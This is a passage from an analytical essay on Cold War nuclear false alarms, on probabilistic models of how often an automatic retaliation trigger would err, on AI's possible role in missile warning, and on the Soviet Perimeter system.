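The case at Thule is the simplest and the least well documented. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers from a research institute in Washington, records only that a new radar picked up echoes from the moon, which generated a report of an attack, and that staff quickly understood it to be false. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than one from a missile, but apparently the engineers had not thought of the moon and had not programmed the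 computer to discard such echoes. In popular accounts, officers were also reassured because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week. Satellites were not yet available to check the radar, so such reasoning mattered more than it did later.

### November 1979 and the missing "no"

On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack for a test somehow reached NORAD's live displays, and the same attack appeared at all four command posts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes a convincing picture of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate sensors or displays wrong at once, so requiring all four posts to agree would not have prevented an automatic launch.

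In a memo to Carter attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, defence secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed discrepancies within 60 seconds. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally, and neither they nor the satellites detected any. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

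A later headline from the National Security Archive says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is almost certainly the opposite of what happened. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives eight minutes, but says NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. NORAD's briefers also told Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. The headline may have omitted the word "no". Brown's six minutes may be the time until the conference's judgement, and the eight minutes the time until NORAD's formal assessment.

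By either figure, a correct assessment could have come too late to inform a president's decision. According to Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defence secretary, Brzezinski believed a president had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation.

Accounts conflict about which forces were alerted. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews also went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. But Brown told Carter in a memo that commanders had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft and ordered no increased alert for any nuclear forces. The memo is more credible because it was secret and addressed to the president, though Brown was also defending his department. Carter wrote on it that the mistake "should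 have been reported to me immediately". Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

Nobody ever reproduced the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was told there was no money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system.

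### June 1980 and a rule that did fire

Brown told Carter in November 1979 that the possibility of another such incident had been eliminated. Within seven months, a faulty 46-cent chip had caused three more false alarms in a different way. NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s.

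At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their planes and told them to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. False numbers later appeared at the Pentagon too.

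The response to the alarm continued after officers had stopped believing it. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a chronology by a NORAD officer (Budura, 1980), the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference 24 minutes after the first false numbers appeared, when NORAD had already judged them false. Hart and Goldwater explained that the duty officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a command plane in the Pacific took off as part of the routine for that kind of conference.

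SAC's response is the closest these records come to a test of a reactive trigger. The duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack, which left the officer little to decide. The rule produced a false response on 3 June and another three days later, when NORAD had put its computers back into the same configuration to reproduce the fault. Engineers had installed software to catch a repeat of the error, but the software did not identify it immediately. SAC sounded the alert about two minutes after the false numbers appeared, and NORAD's formal "no" came roughly 90 seconds after that.

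No great harm followed, because the crews could switch off their engines. Hart and Goldwater defended the order as prudent, since bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack and would need many further steps before bombing anything. That is a good defence of a trigger that readies bombers to escape, but a trigger for launching missiles would need far better evidence, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

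The remedies were partly human and partly automatic. The Pentagon arranged to keep a secure telephone line between the command posts open at all times, according to a fact summary attached to Brzezinski, *Missile Warning Incident*. NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a display of what it was sending out, which it previously could not see. SAC told its duty officer to check NORAD's data against the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

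The fault also shows that a trigger's reliability depends heavily on where it is connected. On 3 June the sensors and NORAD's own displays were correct, but the displays at SAC and the Pentagon were wrong. In November NORAD's display had been wrong too. To avoid both errors, a designer would have to connect the trigger directly to the sensors, bypassing the computers that made their data easier to read.

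### Which night Brzezinski's telephone rang

Gates tells the best-known story from these months in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

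The National Security Archive's 2012 collection and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date the call to 9 November 1979. Wright's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (2016) dates it to 3 June 1980.

The call to Brzezinski more likely came in June than in November. The threat assessment conference that June night ran from about 2:50 to 2:58 a.m. in Washington, and Odom later described listening to it as "eerie". Gates's numbers are also closer to the 200 and 2,020 on the June displays than to the 1,400 of November. NTI's press report *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) places the November alarm in the "morning" but doesn't give the hour. Officials said at the time that they had not thought that alarm urgent enough to notify top officials. The Archive's 2012 account calls their statement misleading because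 of the call to Brzezinski, but if the call came in June, they may have been telling the truth.

One detail in Gates's version, the exercise tape he blamed, does come from the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski probably merged the two. The June date is also puzzling, because the command posts had by then decided that the data were wrong. Either Odom passed on the numbers without the doubts, or the story became more dramatic in the retelling.

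### Petrov's five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from a new group of Soviet satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) inferred the cause from the positions of the satellite and the sun. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the background sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base could then have reflected enough sunlight into the sensors to look like a rocket's exhaust. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in another orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle.

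Petrov believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive strike, so he decided that five missiles were not a real attack. He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and the ground radars showed nothing when missiles should have come into view. The satellites were meant to extend Soviet warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30, so the radars may have needed around 15 minutes to confirm or rule out an attack. Until then, Petrov had to rely mostly on his own reasoning.

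That reasoning was good, but an engineer could have written it down as a rule to ignore small attacks. The rule would have been wrong if the United States had begun by firing a few missiles at Moscow. Petrov's doubts about the satellites are harder to turn into a rule, because they were about whether the system informing him was reliable. A computer can test itself for faults its makers have thought of, but Petrov had reason to doubt the whole system because he knew it had been rushed into service.

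The evidence rests heavily on Petrov's own recollections. Forden and colleagues think the warning may have gone automatically to the General Staff, but they infer this only from his later account of receiving calls for more information. They write that he took no action, whereas in other accounts he rang his superiors to report a false alarm. He also said that investigators afterwards tried to make him a scapegoat. If so, he had the power to doubt the warning but couldn't count on approval for doing so.

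Petrov also could not have launched anything himself, because several levels of command stood above him. Soviet plans in 1983 probably called for waiting to launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. If so, a mistake by Petrov might at worst have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary order readying the missile forces. He deserves credit for his judgement, but the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond the evidence. A machine built to launch when the satellites reported an attack would have bypassed Petrov and everyone above him.

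### Rockets that were really there

Redundant sensors are less useful when a false alarm comes from a real rocket. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radars it looked like the start of an attack, and President Boris Yeltsin said that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The rocket flew north and came down near Spitsbergen.

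The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and a satellite that saw the same launch would only have confirmed it. The operators needed to know where the rocket was going and, ideally, why somebody had launched it. Yeltsin's remark is the main public evidence that the alarm reached him. There is no published Russian chronology like NORAD's, so it is hard to say whether he considered using the system or just had it switched on.

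An American case from 1980 is better documented. The Soviet Union fired missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands during troop training. Such launches were not unusual, but one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. Strategic Air Command (SAC) changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and the president's emergency command plane started rolling as the conference opened. Five minutes later, officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

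These cases support waiting. The flight path resolved the doubt within a few minutes, without anyone needing special insight, but a system designed to respond at the first detection of a launch would have acted before then.

### What people added to the sensors

In November 1979 and June 1980, most of the evidence against the warnings came from satellites and radars that showed no attack. The officers' contribution was to check these sensors, telephone one another and believe the sensors over the more alarming display. According to Hart and Goldwater, the June officers also doubted the data because the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce and differed between command posts. Software could check for both, and the errors look easy to catch, at least in hindsight.

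Defenders of automatic retaliation could also point out that a stricter rule, responding only if satellites and radars independently reported a large attack, would not have launched in any of the five cases, provided it used data directly from the sensors. The naive rule in the table is therefore a weak test of automatic retaliation, because a serious designer would choose a better rule.

But that better rule benefits from hindsight. The moon, a test program and a cheap chip all caused false alarms despite checks that competent engineers had considered adequate, and the next fault might enter where the system combines its two streams of data. GAO judged the failures of November and June preventable, and blamed faulty procedures and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. It also warned that false indications of launches could recur, because no system could cover every exception. NORAD's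 system then had 84 computers and over ten million software instructions. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

The better rule would also leave less time to respond, because radars detect a missile minutes after satellites do. Some of the forces the rule is meant to save might be destroyed before the second confirmation arrived.

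On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedure, the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a call bringing in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. The officers considered making the call but didn't. Odom, who was listening, found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

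The officers were right, although it isn't clear that anyone knew why. Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), Odom reported that the cause of the warning was still undetermined and that a falling Soviet space object now seemed less likely. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the warning to a falling rocket body.

People also made some of these alarms worse. The Pentagon raised the conference level on 3 June to end an alarm that nobody believed, and SAC started its aircraft engines again on 6 June although it had good reason to suspect the chip. Putting a person in front of the display doesn't help much if that person is instructed to act on what it shows.

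### Whether the layers worked

Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. In their view, the machines made mistakes, people evaluated those mistakes correctly, and nothing irrevocable happened. According to Time, Brown likewise told Carter in June 1980 that there was no chance of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. A writer in Warrior Maven who favours keeping land-based missiles writes that, in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars, he has met nobody who knows of a conference that asked a president to consider using a nuclear weapon.

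This is a strong argument against the view that the world survived these nights by luck alone. In each American case, low-level reviewers dismissed the warning, usually within minutes. The row for missile attack conferences is empty, as one would expect if the layers of review worked.

It is less persuasive as a case for automating the response, since the senators and Brown were confident because people could override the computers. The empty row also partly reflects discretion, because the officers of October 1979 kept the defence secretary off the line by not making a call that their procedures required.

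The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from false alarms outside crises. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that a false alarm during a crisis, or alongside a real Soviet test, might have led nervous officers to launch bombers. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s, so it was quite possible for a false alarm to coincide with a test. Nobody can say whether officers would then have trusted the display more, as Sagan suggested, or checked it more carefully.

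One side's precautions can also alarm the other. In a message forwarded by Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979), Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might mistake the American alert for preparation for an attack and respond in kind. An unnamed defence official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. If both countries had set their forces to respond automatically to such readings, a harmless alert in Nebraska might have set off a dangerous one in Russia.

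Secrecy makes the record of false alarms look better than it was. Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet policy in 1979, wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that he was disturbed by "complacency" in handling them. The public did not learn of the first chip alarm, on 28 May 1980, until the Archive published Brown's memo more than 30 years later. Soviet cases are even harder to find, and a nuclear war started by a false alarm would have destroyed most of the archives that could document it. The surviving cases can show how a warning system fails, but not how often it came close to failing completely.

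In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, from June 1980, Odom proposed making the government and its communications tough enough to survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He compared the American war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun.

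## Estimates of how often a triggered response would be a mistake

Historical records can't give a rate for something that has never happened, so analysts use probability models. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the method, which engineers already use for nuclear power and spaceflight. The analyst identifies the sequences of events that could end in disaster and estimates how likely each step is. For a triggered response, the most important part of the analysis is a short calculation about rare events.

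### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

Suppose a nuclear attack occurs once every thousand years on average, and a sensor detects 95% of attacks but also gives five false alarms a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true attack rate. Over a thousand years, the sensor would give about 5,000 false alarms and, on average, slightly less than one true alarm. Only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real, even though the sensor detects 95% of attacks.

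In general, if *a* is the number of attacks per year, *d* the chance of detecting one, and *f* the number of false alarms per year, then:

chance that an alarm is real = (*a* × *d*) ÷ (*a* × *d* + *f*)

= (0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 5) ≈ 0.02%

The probability that an alarm is true is the yearly rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms. Raising detection to 100% leaves this probability at 0.02%, because false alarms would still far outnumber true ones.

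The usual remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose the trigger responds only if two such sensors, a satellite and a radar, raise the alarm within 10 minutes of each other. The chance that both detect a real attack is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which gives 0.0009 true double alarms a year. A false double alarm occurs when the radar gives a false alarm in the 10 minutes before or after the satellite does, a 20-minute window. With five false alarms a year from each sensor and 525,600 minutes in a year, the rate is 5 × 5 × 20 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.00095 a year. The chance that an alarm is real therefore rises to about 49%.

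That result depends on the sensors failing independently. If 1% of each sensor's false alarms came from a fault that affects both, this would add 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 false double alarms a year, or one every 20 years, which is about 50 times the rate of chance coincidences. The chance that a double alarm is real would fall to 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00095 + 0.05), or about 1.7%. Over ten years, the trigger would respond by mistake 0.51 times on average. If the errors arrive at random, the chance of none is e^−0.51, or 60%, so the chance of at least one mistaken response is about 40%, compared with a 1% chance of a real attack in the same period.

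In a crisis an attack is more likely, and the same alarm deserves more belief.

| Attacks expected | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 0.02% | 49% | 1.7% |
| One per 100 years | 0.2% | 90% | 15% |
| One per 10 years (0.8% in a month) | 1.9% | 99% | 64% |
| One per year (8% in a month) | 16% | 99.9% | 95% |

A person who hears an alarm can take the political situation into account, as Petrov did, but a fixed trigger responds the same way whatever the attack rate. With the shared fault, it makes about one mistake in 20 years in every case, because the attack rate doesn't affect how often the sensors err.

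The chance of a mistaken response depends on how long the trigger is armed. If a government armed the two-sensor trigger only for a 30-day crisis, that chance would be about 0.4%. This is the best case for an automatic response, and it depends on the government's decision to arm the system. The estimate also assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis, which is doubtful when both sides are moving forces and watching each other's exercises.

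### Setting the threshold

Somebody has to decide how strong a sensor's reading must be before it counts as a missile. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, describes the two possible errors, which are missing an attack and reporting one that isn't happening. With given sensors, a stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed attacks more common.

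Suppose a stricter setting cuts all false alarms by 90% but lowers each sensor's detection rate from 95% to 80%. The chance of a mistaken response in ten years falls from 40% to about 5%, but the two-sensor trigger misses 36% of attacks instead of 10%. Deciding which setting is better requires a judgement about how bad each error would be.

If 1.7% of double alarms are real, there would be about 56 false ones for each real one, so responding to all of them makes sense only if failing to respond to a real attack is at least 56 times as bad as responding to an imaginary one. This could well be true for interception, since a mistaken shot into an empty sky wastes a missile, while a missed warhead may destroy a city. It is very hard to believe for nuclear retaliation, because a mistaken response would start the war the weapons exist to prevent. Return fire falls between the two, and the harm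 a mistake would do depends on who lives near the launch point.

American procedures already treat these cases differently. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 instruction from the command responsible for US nuclear forces, parts of which may have changed since. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them. Warnings of an attack on the United States must be unambiguous. There is less time to warn of shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, so commanders accept "the increased likelihood of false event reports" in exchange for speed.

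The instruction also lets people move the threshold during a conflict. In peacetime, an operator at a station that warns troops abroad must take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The people who set a threshold make a real choice about the rate of mistakes, though nobody chooses the particular mistakes. This supports part of the claim that people decide what a reactive machine does.

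### From once a year to once in 19,467 years

Marsh used her analysis of the warning system to estimate how often false alarms could start a war. She counted six threat assessment conferences over six years and assumed one false alarm a year. She calculated that if the United States launched its missiles on the report of a single type of sensor, the average time before an accidental war could be as short as one year. This was a lower bound on the time, since the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade a president.

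She then required both satellites and radars to indicate an attack. For land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive, she allowed three minutes to launch a response, so the second false alarm had to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.005%, which raises the average time between such coincidences to 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, with a nine-minute window, she got 58,400 years. She concluded that under such a policy a president could be "virtually assured of making the correct response decision".

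This calculation assumes that the two types of sensor fail independently. If only one in a hundred of her yearly false alarms had a cause that affected both, the wait would fall from 19,467 years to about a century. A shared fault somewhere in the system was plausible after the incident with the test software in November 1979.

Marsh also criticised an earlier model by the researcher Bereanu, in which a false alarm automatically launches American missiles, Soviet sensors detect them, and the Soviet Union automatically launches its own. She objected that people stood between the warning computers and the missiles. That was a good objection to Bereanu's description of the 1980s, but automatic retaliation on both sides would create the system he modelled.

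### False alarms during a crisis

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, reached a much more worrying result. They modelled the steps from an alarm to a launch mathematically, using NORAD's published conference counts. They concluded that short missile flight times would leave almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from a real one unless governments adopted launch on warning. If governments did adopt it, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. A leader could still refuse to act on such an alarm, but with an automatic trigger, the chance of the false alarm would also be the chance of a mistaken attack.

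The result depends on whether officers can dismiss an alarm before time runs out. Later modellers expressed the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at that point as e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve and there are 149 evaluative conferences a year, as in 1980, a government with about 20 minutes to decide would face an unresolved alarm roughly once every two years. With the same sensors but only 3.25 minutes to decide, a plausible figure for submarine missiles, it would face 59 a year.

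Marsh raised a serious objection to using these counts in a model, which is that earlier work by Sennott and Crissey had treated every evaluative conference as a false alarm, when officers had called many of them in response to actual launches. The number of conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, which she attributed to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules on when to confer. If she was right, part of the apparent danger came from how the military counted these events.

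### The 2013 model and its guesses

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built the most detailed published model described here. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. The main branch requires a false alarm to reach a threat assessment conference, officers to promote it to a missile attack conference, and a leader to order a launch. Another branch, in which nuclear terrorism is mistaken for a missile attack, contributed much less to the risk. They assumed that false alarms occur at random at a steady average rate, then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing values for the uncertain inputs from a range.

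| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US–Russian crises | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year in each country | American records, 1977–83 |
| Share of alarms suggesting land-based rather than submarine missiles | Anything from 0 to 100% | A guess |
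| Chance that a leader launches, in calm times | Average of one in three | One case, Norway's 1995 rocket |
| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No case at all |

Barrett and colleagues' median estimate was a 0.9% chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in response to a false alarm. The mean was 2%, and the 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%. They advised readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular values. The inputs that mattered most included the time available, the number of threat assessment conferences, and the chance that a leader would launch.

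The last of these rests on almost no evidence. When an event has never happened, the method assigns it a probability that shrinks as more opportunities pass without it. That probability averages one in two before any opportunity has arisen and one in three after one has passed. A historian who thinks leaders would almost always wait could reasonably replace both figures with much smaller ones, which would lower the estimated risk proportionally.

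When Barrett and colleagues used the same method with a lower assumed number of false alarms, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. Fewer past alarms meant less evidence that officers reliably stop them, so the model's estimate of the danger from each remaining alarm rose. That increase reflects the modellers' limited evidence rather than a property of the warning system.

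The model is more informative about how much people reduce the risk. If a launch automatically followed every missile attack conference, the one-in-three and one-in-two chances would both become 100%, and the mean risk would rise from about 2% to about 5% a year. If the trigger were connected one step earlier, to threat assessment conferences, the two countries together would launch by mistake about 1.7 times a year. Nearly all of the difference between 1.7 and 0.02 mistaken launches a year comes from officers who decline to pass the alarm upwards, the further sensor readings they consult, and leaders who decline to launch. Some of the sensor checks could be automated, so not all of that reduction depends on people.

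More time also lowered the median. It fell from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.5% if each secretly took its missiles off alert half the time.

In an appendix, Barrett and colleagues report that the two-sensor rule weakens in a crisis. They quote Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to war, one false alarm from satellites or radars could therefore produce high confidence of an attack. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

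In the invented example, this change would undo most of the benefit of the second sensor. At one attack per ten years, an alarm from two sensors with a shared fault is 64% likely to be real, compared with only 1.9% for an alarm from one sensor. A trigger that relied on one sensor for a 30-day crisis would have about a 34% chance of responding by mistake, compared with 0.4% for two. It is reasonable to believe an alarm more readily when war seems near, but counting the expectation of war as a second sensor gives it far too much weight.

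### How far the models can be trusted

Barrett and colleagues assumed that Soviet and Russian procedures worked much like American ones. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives strong reasons to doubt this. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. Their forces, including in Petrov's time, would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and even then the leaders could choose not to respond.

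Moonlight, clouds and test software are hard to mistake for a nuclear explosion, so waiting for one before responding removes most of the false alarms in these models. If Russia still waits for an explosion, roughly half of the modelled risk may disappear. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data about missiles in flight. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same, and that the new wording may be meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

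Other estimates are of a similar order of magnitude. Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) used Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities with evidence, and found that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years was above 50%, or about 1% a year if spread evenly. But that figure covers deliberate escalation and conventional wars that turn nuclear as well as retaliation for an attack that never happened, so it doesn't isolate the risk from a trigger. Hellman also estimated about 1% a year from all causes, but the 2013 model took its crisis rate from him, so the agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems.

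History doesn't narrow the range much. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 8% a year. Their false-alarm data were 30 years old, because NORAD had stopped releasing the numbers in the mid-1980s. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) still cites 1,152 "moderately serious false alarms", nearly three a week. That total is close to the 999 evaluative conferences in Marsh's table for 1977–83, so it probably counts conferences, some of which were about real launches.

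When people decide whether to respond, the weakest input to the estimate is the chance that a leader would launch. An automatic response removes that input, so the estimate depends mainly on how often all the sensors and computers make the same mistake at once. In the invented example, raising the share of false alarms that fool all of them from zero to 1% raises the chance of a mistaken response in ten years from about 1% to 40%. None of these models includes a measurement of that share, and a designer who put it at 0.1% would have no data to prove it.

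### Whether AI will make warning more accurate

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports the optimists' view that AI, because it can process so much data so quickly, could lower both the chance of reporting an imaginary attack and the chance of missing a real one. Moving a threshold lowers one only by raising the other. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives examples of how AI might help. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or detect that strange readings came from a faulty sensor.

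These improvements are plausible, but fault detection of the kind Agahi describes would do much more to prevent mistaken responses by an automatic trigger than better recognition of missiles would. In the two-sensor example, if AI removes nine-tenths of each sensor's ordinary false alarms, the chance of a mistaken response in ten years falls only from 40% to 39%. If it removes nine-tenths of the shared faults instead, the chance falls to about 6%.

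AI could also create shared faults. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, an error in that model can affect both interpretations. If the shared portion rose from 1% to 2%, the ten-year chance of a mistaken response would rise to about 64%.

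Software is also hard to train for this task because nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers have test launches, space launches and simulations, which may teach software to recognise a rocket very well but include no large attack with real decoys and jamming. Training on simulated attacks also carries a risk. The false alarm of November 1979 was caused by a simulated attack, and software trained on similar simulations might have identified it as a real attack with great confidence.

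Testing can't easily provide the missing estimate. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives a false double alarm less than once in a thousand years, engineers would need about 3,000 years of operation without one. They can replay old recordings much faster than real time, but the recordings contain only faults that have already occurred.

All the calculations so far treat errors as accidents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that clever adversaries can manipulate frontier AI systems, the most advanced general models, and that leaders who overlook this may rely on them too much in a crisis. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites an earlier study by Geist and Lohn that raises a similar concern about nuclear decisions. An adversary can try to fool two sensors at once and choose when to do it, so a low rate of accidental errors offers little protection against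 deception.

An enemy state has an obvious reason to hide a real attack from the software but less reason to fake one, since it would be the target of the response. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight might have more reason to fake an attack. A person can be fooled too, but can also consider who would benefit from the alarm. Software might be able to do the same if its makers gave it the relevant information, but that would give a deceiver more information to forge.

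AI has already contributed to a false warning outside the missile-warning system. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report from spring 2026, during the war with Iran, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to four anonymous sources. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a large language model to generate the report. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, so it isn't clear how much the software contributed to the error.

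Boarding a ship is far less serious than nuclear war, and the headline of Biddle's article probably overstates the danger. But strategic intelligence is one of the three sources Blair described. If a similar report had wrongly indicated preparations for a missile attack, that report and a false warning from one sensor would have been enough to satisfy NORAD's crisis rule.

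## Retaliation schemes that were built or proposed

A nuclear attack could kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. A government that fears this can launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land, authorize commanders in advance to retaliate, or build a machine that passes on the launch order after the leaders are dead. The United States has relied mostly on the first two. The Soviet Union built such a machine, called Perimeter, and considered running it without a human crew.

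### How Perimeter works

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave an early public description of Perimeter, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. The journalist David Hoffman added more about its crew in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). Together, their accounts give this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system. The General Staff, the highest military body, sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
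2. Duty officers go down to their bunker, a hardened concrete globe deep underground.
3. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shaking of the ground.
4. Other equipment checks whether the bunker still has contact with the General Staff.
5. If there have been explosions and the lines are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers in the bunker.
6. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets broadcast launch orders to missile fields across the country.
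7. The nuclear missiles fire when they receive the signal, without any action by their own crews.

Nicholas Thompson reported in Wired in 2009 that Perimeter would shut down at the fourth step if the lines still worked and no further sign of attack came for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, because surviving leaders could give the order themselves.

The Soviet Union tested the chain on 13 November 1984. American intelligence saw two long-range missiles take off 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary exercise. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, according to an essay in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, the colonel assigned to make the troubled system work.

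Perimeter's trigger is much stricter than "respond when the display shows an attack", and none of the well-known false alarms would have met it. But two of its conditions, nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, can have the same cause. A single nuclear explosion near Moscow might both shake the ground and cut communication lines, whether it came from an American missile, a terrorist's bomb or an accident with a Soviet warhead. RAND, an American research institute, listed a false indication of attack from this system as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

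### What the officers in the bunker decide

Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that the three or four officers had to follow a checklist to establish whether the switch was on, whether they had lost all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions held, they were "empowered to launch the retaliation". Blair had given the crew a smaller role. In that account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while the rest of the system ran automatically.

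No published order shows whether the crew had to launch whenever the three conditions held. If they did, the checklist was a trigger that people operated by hand, and an officer could refuse only by disobeying. If the crew had the power to launch but no orders to do so, an officer could decline without disobeying.

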